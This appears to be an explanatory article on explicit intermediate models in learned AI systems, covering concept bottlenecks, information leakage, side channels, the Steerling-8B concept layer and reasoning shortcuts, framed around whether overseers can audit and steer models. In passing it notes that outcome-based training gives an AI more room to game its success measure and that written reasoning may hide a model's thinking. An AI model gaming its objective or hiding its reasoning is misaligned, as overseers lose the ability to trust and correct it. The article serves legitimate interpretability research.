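# Explicit intermediate models inside learned AI systems: whether they help people audit and steer them

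## What an explicit intermediate model is and what overseers want from it

An explicit intermediate model is a part of a learned AI system, between the input and the output, whose variables have meanings that people fixed in advance. A learned system gets most of its behaviour from training on examples, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody assigns meanings to the weights, so engineers who inspect them can usually understand little. Designers can instead make one stage of the computation take a known form, such as a list of detected objects, a set of physical quantities or a plan in a formal language. The people responsible for the system, such as its engineers, an outside auditor or a regulator, can then inspect that stage and perhaps correct it.

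In a simplified example, a car has a camera and an automatic brake. A neural network, the most common kind of learned system, takes in the camera images and outputs the car's speed v, in metres per second, and the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres. A hand-written rule then decides when to brake. Ignoring reaction time, a car that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the rule applies the brakes when v²/(2a) exceeds d. At v = 15 m/s and a = 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 225/12 = 18.75 m, so the car brakes for an obstacle at 18 m but not for one at 20 m. The explicit intermediate model consists of v, d and the formula. An investigator who wants to know why the car braked can look up the two numbers and redo the arithmetic.

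### Three arrangements

In the car as described, v and d form a bottleneck because everything that reaches the brakes must pass through them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same design to image classifiers. One network, g, maps an image x to human-specified concepts, and a second, f, maps the concepts to the prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the output was a grade of arthritis. The drawback in the car is that neither v nor d contains anything about ice, so the rule brakes too late on an icy road even when the camera clearly shows the ice.

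An engineer might fix that by adding a second path from the camera to the brakes. The dashboard still displays v and d, but other information now bypasses them. Koh and colleagues distinguish two versions of this design. In the first, the network computes the concepts and the output separately from the same image, so overwriting a concept doesn't change the output. In the second, the output stage takes in both the concepts and the image, so overwriting v has some effect, but the original evidence about speed still reaches the output stage through the image. In both versions, the dashboard can be perfectly accurate and still explain very little about the braking.

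A readable final formula does not fix this. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a model that ends in a simple weighted sum but has a side channel that already contains the finished answer, so the sum is easy to follow but does not explain how the model reached that answer. They also point out that a simple final step can increase the dependence on the side channel. A weighted sum of v and d cannot compute v², so training would push that part of the calculation into the side channel, even though v and d are all the rule needs.

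The explicit model can also serve as a separate checker. Suppose another network, which can use anything in the image, proposes to continue at the present speed. Before the command takes effect, the checker calculates the 18.75 m, compares it with d and rejects the proposal if the obstacle is nearer. (Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has a validation layer of this general kind in its cars.) In this role, the explicit model can only reject proposals. It catches only the faults that its rule can express, and it can pass a dangerous plan if the network that supplies v and d has misread the scene.

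### How training can empty the variables of meaning

Suppose the engineers have many recordings, each labelled with whether the car should have braked. They first replace the on/off threshold with a smooth braking score, so that small changes register. Then they run the system, measure the error of its final decision, calculate how much each weight contributed to that error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this over the whole collection. This is end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts of a system together to reduce the error of the final output, so the objective here contains no term for speed.

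If the engineers let training adjust a as well, the trouble is immediate. A network that outputs v = 30 with a = 24 gets 900/48 = 18.75 m, exactly the stopping distance it got from the true values. The coincidence is general. Multiply every speed by k and the deceleration by k², and the k² cancels:

(kv)² / (2k²a) = v² / (2a)

Every decision on every recording stays the same, so nobody can distinguish the true speeds from the doubled ones with any amount of braking data. But an auditor would read 108 km/h off the dashboard of a car doing 54. Fixing a at 6 by hand does not solve this, because the network can double the speeds and quadruple the distances, which again leaves every decision unchanged.

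What does settle it is a second set of labels, for the variables themselves. Koh and colleagues call the resulting scheme a joint bottleneck. It minimises the task error plus a weight λ times the error of the named variables. For the car, with hats marking the network's outputs, the joint loss on each recording is:

loss = braking error + λ [(v̂ − v)² + (d̂ − d)²]

Doubling the speed now adds 15² × λ = 225λ to the loss without improving braking, so the loss is lower at the true value for any positive λ.

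That example was a tie, but a false speed can also produce better braking than the true one. On a wet road the car may manage only 3 m/s² of deceleration, and it then needs 37.5 m to stop. The rule still assumes 6 m/s². A network that can see the wet surface brakes at the right moment if it outputs a speed of about 21.2 m/s, since 21.2²/12 is about 37.5. Whether training favors this output depends on how heavily λ penalizes the error in the speed. The speed variable would then also carry information about the road surface, which is an instance of leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured leakage on synthetic data and reports 95.9% task accuracy from predicted concepts where the true concepts supported only 74.5%. When logical rules replace the braking formula, wrong readings that still yield right answers are called reasoning shortcuts.

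Koh and colleagues note that the system becomes an ordinary end-to-end network as λ goes to zero, and approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit. In sequential training, engineers train the concept network first and then fit the final stage to its outputs. Engineers can also train the final stage independently, on the true concept values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says independent training gives the closest match between concepts and human meanings, but notes that the final stage learns from perfect values and must then work with noisy ones. The best λ varies by task. Koh and colleagues searched for the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for a set of bird photographs.

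### Five questions and their tests

Whether an explicit model is any use to an overseer comes down to five questions, and each has its own test.

The first concerns grounding, which is whether a variable tracks the thing in the world it is named after. For the car, engineers compare v with a wheel sensor and d with a laser rangefinder, using recordings held out of training. Koh and colleagues similarly measure concept accuracy on held-out images. They warn that if these images share the quirks of the training images, a model can score well by exploiting a coincidence. For example, a network that guesses speed from the type of road would pass on ordinary traffic but fail in a motorway traffic jam.

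Reliance is how much the output changes when someone changes or removes a variable of the explicit model. If there is a side channel, testers can also remove that instead. Debot and Marra replace the side channel's value for the current input with one drawn from its average behaviour over the training data, and count how often the prediction stays the same. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score; at 100%, removing the side channel never changes an answer. They estimate the score from a finite test set and use Hoeffding's inequality for the margin of error. For 1,000 inputs at 95% confidence, the inequality gives about 4.3 percentage points either way; their worked example gives two, which is too low. Existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and penalising disagreement between predictions with and without the side channel during training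 reduced this substantially.

Steering requires more than reliance, because the output must also move in the right direction. People test this with an intervention, in which they overwrite a variable by hand and run the rest of the system on the new value. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, corrects that entry and gets a revised grade. The intervention changes only the model's value, so entering a lower speed for a car does not itself slow the car.

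To measure how much a bottleneck reduces performance, engineers compare it with an unrestricted network trained on the same data. On the bird photographs, which cover 200 species, the joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues misidentified 19.9% and the standard network 17.5%. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate.

The last question is whether the intermediate model loses its meaning when the whole system is trained for its final task. To answer it, researchers have to run the grounding test at least twice, before and after end-to-end training, or at several values of λ, because a good result from an early version proves little about the deployed one.

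A model that passes one test may still fail another. When there is a side channel, the dashboard may be well grounded even though the brakes don't use it. In the car with doubled speeds, the brakes depend entirely on v, but v is false. An operator who notices the false 30 and corrects it to 15 makes things worse. The rule still uses a = 24, so it now computes a stopping distance of 225/48, or about 4.7 m, and the car brakes some 14 m too late.

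### Where the idea came from and why it has returned

In AI safety, the idea goes back at least to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* recounts that part of his work in the 2010s concerned approval-directed agents, systems that would do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. In Arbital's *Learning representations*, he applied this approach to a system's inner workings. A network that captions images builds some internal representation of the scene, and training normally shapes that representation into whatever produces the best captions. Christiano wanted people to judge the representation itself, and training to follow their judgement instead of final performance. He saw two obstacles. Human feedback is very expensive, and the human has to understand both the representation and the reasons for it. He was unsure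 whether good performance requires end-to-end training, and he did not recommend the problem to safety researchers as especially promising.

The research organisation Ought (2022), which credits Christiano for much of its thinking, generalised the concern into a contrast between process-based and outcome-based systems. A process-based system consists of steps that people understand, and each step is supervised. In an outcome-based system, the final result is supervised, and training shapes the parts in whatever way improves that result. Ought's example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of MuZero's components predicts the next state from the current state and an action, much as a world model would, but training tuned all the components together for reward and mutual consistency, so the "states" need not correspond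 to anything a person would recognise.

Ought preferred process-based systems because they can work on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting decades ahead, and because they give an AI less opportunity to game the measure of success. But it acknowledged that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single metric, and that such training "messes with the meaning of the components". Researchers in both vision and language processing had started with structured systems and then abandoned them. Ought hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts, though it conceded that this would hold only for individual systems.

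A reader of Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, doubted that the people who maintain such a system would add that protection when they are under strong pressure to optimise the outcome. The same reader suggested a commercial reason for readable interfaces to survive. A maker of robot arms could connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network through a shared description of objects, and spread the training cost over many products. This argument seems stronger because it doesn't require anyone to put legibility ahead of performance. However, while this incentive would preserve an interface between the two networks, the interface would stay meaningful only to the extent that training kept it so.

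The alternative to building in a readable part is to interpret the network after training, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made a complete understanding of networks less of a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed above all to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in present systems and the worry that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Explanations found after training can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo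 and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Some concepts may also be absent from the network. When Koh and colleagues used simple linear readouts to look for bird attributes inside a standard network, they got 9.3% of them wrong, against about 3% for the bottlenecks.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are legible after all, and that poor tools and avoidable design faults made an early, much-studied image network look tangled. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, auditors will have less need of a purpose-built model for reading a network. But a meaning that researchers discover in a neuron still lacks a definition chosen beforehand to test against, which the braking rule has.

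Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is readable, but unlike an explicit intermediate model, its words have no fixed executable meaning. A model can write "the car is doing 15 m/s" and then not use that figure in its answer, whereas in the braking rule a v of 15 always contributes 225 to the sum. Lindsey also reports that a recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Text that a second model generates from a network's internal activity has a related weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found such descriptions useful in audits, but their training method does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

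## Models that must name concepts before they answer

Unlike written reasoning, a concept bottleneck model gives an auditor values that people defined before training. In the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues built, an image network turns a photograph into 112 scores, one for each named attribute, such as a red wing. Each score corresponds to a probability that the bird has the attribute. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each of 200 species, and the species with the highest sum is the answer. An auditor can read the 112 probabilities and work out how much each attribute added to the winning sum.

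Researchers had built classifiers like this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues returned to the design in 2020 to measure how much accuracy it loses with modern networks.

### The original experiments on birds and knees

The bird images came from a public collection of 11,788 photographs. Its attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This helps a bottleneck because each species then has one fixed list of attributes. The medical data consisted of 36,369 knee X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 3. Two knees with the same grade could differ in the ten clinical variables.

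For each task, they trained the final stage in three ways: on the true concepts (independent), on the trained concept network's predictions (sequential), and together with the concept network (joint). The table gives errors on held-out images. The knee column gives root-mean-square error in grade points.

| Training | Birds misidentified | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
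| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential version matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use these same ten variables to assign the grade, so the list covers most of the information needed for the task. On the bird task, joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the species error adjust the concept values. This did not appear to make the concepts less accurate, since the joint version got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the other two.

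Predicting concepts first also reduced errors when a misleading cue changed. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that placed each bird species against its own type of background, then changed which background went with which species for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so a network learning to recognize that attribute sees it against many backgrounds and has less opportunity to rely on the background instead. Koh and colleagues caution that a different list of concepts, or a different kind of change, might bring no such benefit.

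The researchers simulated an expert's interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee variables cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best once all ten were correct, as expected, because its final stage had trained on true values. However, no radiologist took part, and the simulated expert in the bird task never made a mistake.

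Two of the knee results show that good scores for both concepts and grades do not guarantee that corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ, the weight on concept errors, from 1 to 0.01, supplying the true concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. When they replaced the final stage, a small neural network, with a simple weighted sum, corrections helped less, although the model was just as accurate without them. They could not explain the difference.

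### How a probability can carry the answer

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of crows and ravens, and the only concept on the list is "black wings". Both species have black wings, so a model that received only the concept's true value could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

Joint training can get around this by encoding the species in the concept's score. Suppose the concept network gives black wings a probability of 0.97 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both round to "yes", so an auditor who checks the concept finds it 100% accurate. But the final stage receives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 3.48 for crows and 4.60 for ravens. If it subtracts 4.04 and multiplies by 10, it gets about −5.6 for crows and +5.6 for ravens, which correspond to probabilities of 0.4% and 99.6% that the bird is a raven. The model now identifies nearly every bird, although the dashboard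 shows black wings for both species.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. With the usual logarithmic loss, an output of 0.97 instead of 0.99 adds 0.020 to the concept loss for each crow, or 0.010 averaged over both species. The species loss falls from 0.693, the value for random guessing, to 0.004. The concept loss's weight, λ, would have to be about 68 to cancel that gain, and training could then produce a finer code, such as 0.989 and 0.990, with a larger multiplier.

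*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage generally using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage about the task occurs when the predicted value of a concept reveals more about the answer than the true value does. In the example, the true concept contains zero bits of information about the species and the predicted probability contains one. A predicted value can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

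Leakage can make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. On the birds, Koh and colleagues marked an attribute as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the scores in training. In the collection of crows and ravens, that percentile is 4.60, which is the ravens' score. If an overseer looks at a crow and correctly confirms that its wings are black, the crow is given the ravens' score and the model's answer changes to "raven".

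Two papers from 2021 established the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* used synthetic experiments to show how much accuracy leaked information can add. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) returned to the bird and knee images and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. According to the summary in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the image into the concepts, and independent training came closest to the intended behaviour. Under all three methods, though, the concepts often did not depend on meaningful parts of the image.

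Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 erases the difference between 0.97 and 0.99, but researchers have found leakage in rounded concepts too. In a long list of concepts, a regular pattern of wrong values can encode extra information.

### Penalising the extra information

Galliamov and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by changing what training rewards. With X for the image, Z for the network's internal representation, C for the concept values and Y for the label, their objective is to maximise

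I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

where I is mutual information. The last term penalises concepts for containing information about the image, and the middle term rewards information about the label. They set β to 0.5 and tested two approximations of the objective on six kinds of concept model.

On the birds, one of these approximations raised a joint bottleneck's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. A network without concepts reached 91.9% in the same tests, so the penalty closed little of the gap, which was far larger than in 2020. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but several models became slightly less accurate on a set of animal photographs.

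The effect on leakage was clearer. The penalty lowered a score for impurity within individual concepts from 4.69 to 2.01. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the score rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. Removing those concepts therefore increased leakage much more than the penalty reduced it.

The paper also reports intervention curves, which show accuracy as a simulated expert corrects more and more groups of concepts. With the penalty, the area under the curve, which the paper defines as the average accuracy along it, rose from 54.4 to 65.6 on the birds and from 84.8 to 91.5 on the animals. Both bird figures are lower than the accuracy of the same type of model before any correction, which does not fit the steady rise the paper describes for penalised models. The comparison between the two is probably more trustworthy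 than either number. The penalised model's advantage also depended on a good list of concepts. When random values replaced 64 of the bird concepts, it scored 30.5 and the ordinary model scored 32.1.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. Under the formula, the code for crows and ravens still improves the objective, because it adds one bit to I(C;Y) and the penalty subtracts only half a bit. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in their trained models, they also found that some ordinary bottlenecks contained less information about the image than the penalised versions did. They attribute this to ordinary training discarding useful information along with the noise.

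### The price of a side channel

Designers can add a side channel to carry extra information rather than letting it leak into the named values. Debot and Marra measured how much accuracy a side channel adds and how much of the prediction then depends on it. They used 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where the listed facial attributes do not fully determine the answer, and pairs of handwritten digits, where the two digits are all a model needs to give their sum.

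On the digits, models with a neural network as their final stage could reach high accuracy without the side channel. They still relied on it when trained only for accuracy, but not after Debot and Marra added their training penalty for doing so. Models with a linear final stage could not combine the digits properly, so they were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

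On the face images, engineers could trade some accuracy to give the concepts a larger role, and in one case the loss was tiny. A linear model that predicted whether a person looked young was 84.94% accurate when trained without the penalty, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed values in the side channel. With the penalty, its accuracy was 84.75% and the large weights belonged to named attributes such as grey hair. An engineer who never measured reliance on the side channel would have no reason to prefer the second model.

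Debot and Marra also note that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel contains much of the information behind the answer. Testing corrections therefore cannot replace testing how much the model relies on the side channel.

### Whether an incomplete list justifies leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect, because a list of concepts for a real task almost always misses something, and a model confined to that list will be inaccurate. To show this, the paper cuts the bird list to 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did.

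The defence covers only leakage that meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the unnamed part contains whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localisation means the information about each concept sits in the part that an intervention overwrites. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the model's error in predicting the species when all the concepts are set to their true values. Without this term, models with large side channels barely responded to corrections. With it, the leaky model did respond, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected.

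The paper also compares how the two models use the concepts by listing, for each species, the five values with the largest weights in the final layer. On average, the leaky model and the strict bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

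The practical half of this argument is convincing. Few people would deploy a classifier for its pure concepts if it were wrong more than half the time, and a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its errors either. But an overseer wants to know why the system gave a particular answer, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from unnamed information. Comparing the weights does not settle how much the answers depend on that information, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The score that Debot and Marra propose would be a more direct test. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may weaken interventions when conditions change and may help a model exploit misleading correlations. The paper sets these concerns aside because they apply to neural networks in general, but an overseer still has to deal with them.

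The argument supports a separate, visible side channel better than leakage inside a named value, because testers can disconnect a side channel and count how many answers change. To test for leakage in the same way, they would already have to suspect that the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 in a named value matters.

### When people correct only some of the concepts

An overseer rarely has time to check every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people correct only a few. They define the harm of a set of corrections as the change it causes in the model's average task loss, so a positive number means that accurate corrections made the predictions worse.

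For example, suppose a concept network misses red wings on birds photographed in shadow, and the side channel registers the shadow. The final stage learns that "no red wing" together with "shadow" means a red-winged blackbird. An overseer then corrects the first value to "red wing". The final stage had relied on the error, and its training never included "red wing" together with "shadow", so its answer could be anything. Verghese and colleagues prove that this kind of harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The June paper had already acknowledged that the two conditions do not guarantee useful interventions, since the final stage also matters.

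The researchers drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes recorded for the bird photographs. They trained models with a side channel on each list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With the training term from the June paper, it lowered the loss slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its starting point at some stage.

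A new training term, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss, reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average of the worst increases from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%. The problem was worse when the list left more of the task unexplained, which is also when a side channel is most useful.

These harms are small on average, and they are changes in loss, which also reflects the model's confidence, so they do not show that 91% of correction sequences produced wrong species. They do suffice to show that a test in which the expert corrects everything can miss problems an ordinary user would meet. Engineers should instead test the small sets of corrections that people are likely to make. A side channel is one possible cause of the harms. Verghese and colleagues point out another, which is that correcting one of two closely related concepts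 can create a combination the final stage has never seen.

### A language model with a concept layer

A complete list of concepts is even less realistic for general text than for birds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an attempt by the developer Guide Labs to build a language model around a very long list of concepts. The model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

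They set five conditions for calling such a model interpretable. Nativeness requires the concept values to be part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement requires the contribution attributed to a concept to predict how the output will change when someone edits that concept's value. Validity requires training to have covered the kind of edit people make. Interpretation requires a concept's description to match what its value tracks, as in the grounding test. Coverage requires the concepts to account for at least a set share of each prediction, with the remainder reported. A value labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender can satisfy the first three conditions but fails interpretation.

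Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling, since nobody could label more than a trillion words by hand. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list contains 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller network to assign these concepts, and it labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

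Nine annotators checked a small sample of 100 concepts, seeing each concept's most typical words but not its name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them noisy or incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators also rated candidate names from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names taken from similar concepts. The naming step seems sound, but it is less certain whether the labels fit individual passages. On unseen text, a language model acting as judge gave the labelling network's choices an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5.

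#### What passes through the layer

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens (words or parts of words) and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position, the main network produces a vector h, from which an ordinary model would compute its word directly. The concept layer first splits this vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum over the named concepts, each with a learned vector that the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, has the same form but uses roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The remainder is ε. Because the output stage is linear, each part contributes separately to the score of every possible word, and the contributions add up exactly to that score.

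Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always sum to the original h. Everything in h can therefore still reach the output, so this is not a bottleneck. To discourage the model from relying on ε, training randomly drops it and rewards the unnamed concepts for capturing what the named ones miss. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but an auditor cannot tell from that figure how much the named concepts account for alone. Removing ε would have forced everything through the two sets of concepts, but in smaller trials this reduced capability so much that the developers kept ε.

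The labels also mark whole passages rather than the specific words where a concept applies. Training therefore combines a concept's activations k at the hidden tokens into one probability for the passage, 1 − Π(1 − k). An activation of only 0.02 at each of 150 hidden tokens gives a combined probability of 95%, so a model can satisfy the label without locating the concept in any particular word.

To limit leakage, training replaced the predicted named concepts with those from the labels, much as independent training does in an image bottleneck. It did this every time at first, and later about half the time. In the last third of the main training run, a measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to this weaker supervision and to a schedule that by then hid most of the input words. The rise had not appeared in their small trials,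 so a concept layer that keeps the two parts separate in a small model may not do so in a large one.

#### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small performance penalty that stays fixed as the models grow, while their measures of interpretability improve. The layer's share of all parameters falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. The paper acknowledges that this makes the smallest models poor evidence about large ones. For the diffusion models with concepts, the estimate of the lowest loss that any amount of scaling could reach has a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to rule out a substantial penalty at much larger sizes.

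Steerling-8B was first trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. Its average benchmark score came within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This result is respectable, but it does not show how much the concept layer affects performance, because the models also differ in other ways. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had causes other than the concept layer. After the first stage of training, it answered only 29.8% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. In a trial, training it on 10 billion more tokens with a gentler schedule for hiding words raised this to 41.6%.

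#### Steering by concept

An operator steers the model towards a concept by adding that concept's vector to the network's internal state while the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on a version of the model from late in the first stage of training, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

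| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Concept vector added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse text, and prompting worked better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, so their readable values stayed near zero even while the operator was pushing the model towards them. The concept layer's exact arithmetic doesn't prevent this, because steering adds the vector in earlier layers and the rest of the network then transforms it. Madsen and colleagues attribute both failures to violating their own validity condition, since training had not included such edits. They added a phase of training with steering to the second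 stage.

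## Logical rules applied to learned symbols

The concept models described so far learn their final stage from data and need labels for their concepts. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people write the final stage as logical rules. A neural network turns the raw input into symbols, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", and the rules turn the symbols into an answer. Developers usually train the network with labels for the answers only, since labelling every symbol in every input is expensive.

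*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule gives a 0.92 probability that the car must stop. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answer more probable but does not change the rule. DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, works this way.

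In DeepProbLog, the symbols form a bottleneck, and every answer complies with the rules. Some other systems that use rules do not guarantee this. With a method called semantic loss, the network can output its own answer alongside the symbols, and training penalises it when the two conflict under the rules. The rules are not used after training, so an answer may break them.

Even with a strict bottleneck, the symbol "red light" may not correspond to red lights. Marconato and colleagues say a reasoning shortcut occurs when a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but has learned the wrong meanings for its symbols. The symbol's value is then false, unlike in leakage, where extra information is added to a value that may otherwise be right.

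### Right sums from wrong digits

Their simplest example uses images of handwritten digits. The network assigns each image a digit from 0 to 9, one image at a time, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. The training set contains only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. This assignment gets both right:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
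| Symbol the network outputs | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The sums become 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the data with the same training error, and 59 of them are wrong. A wrong assignment causes errors only when the digits occur in a new combination. For example, given a 4 and a 2, the system above adds 3 and 4 and answers 7.

Training on two new sums would help, even though thousands more images of the same two sums would not. If the network learns that 5 + 5 = 10, it has to read a 5 as 5, and the first example then forces it to read the 4 as 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read the 3 as 3, and therefore the 2 as 2. When training covers every pair of digits and the network processes each image separately, no shortcut remains, because each digit added to itself gives a different sum. A network that processes both images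 together can still report the two digits in the wrong order, because swapping them doesn't change the sum.

### A pedestrian reported as a red light

New combinations do not help in the driving example. The rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically, so a network that swaps the two symbols still gives the right answer in every scene. Of the four combinations of the two symbols, one means "go" and three mean "stop". A network that processes the whole image can make more complicated errors, because it could report any of the three "stop" combinations for each of the three situations that require stopping. That makes 3³ = 27 possible assignments, 26 of them wrong. If the rule also requires a green light before the car may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of assignments rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

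None of this affects the car's decisions while the rule stays the same, and the network with exchanged symbols made no mistakes there. But suppose engineers reuse it in an ambulance and add a rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. During an emergency, a person steps into the road where there is no red light. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule applies and the ambulance drives on.

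Even before anyone changed the rule, each time the car stopped for a person, its record wrongly listed a red light as the reason.

### Counting the assignments that fit

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats shortcuts as a constraint problem. The question is how many ways of matching the network's outputs to symbols satisfy all the constraints. Engineers can investigate this before training.

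In their opening example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The only constraints are that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. The first output can take any of the four values, which fixes the last. The middle outputs take the remaining two values in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 valid assignments. The constraints are symmetric because swapping the two terms of a sum doesn't change it, and further examples of the same sums add no new constraints. Labels break the symmetry. Knowing that the second output is 1 leaves two assignments, and also knowing that the first is 0 leaves only the correct one.

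Checking whether any two symbols can trade places misses some of these symmetries. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs in which each is one more than the last, and 0 follows 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Shifting all three values together keeps the constraints satisfied, but swapping any two breaks a constraint.

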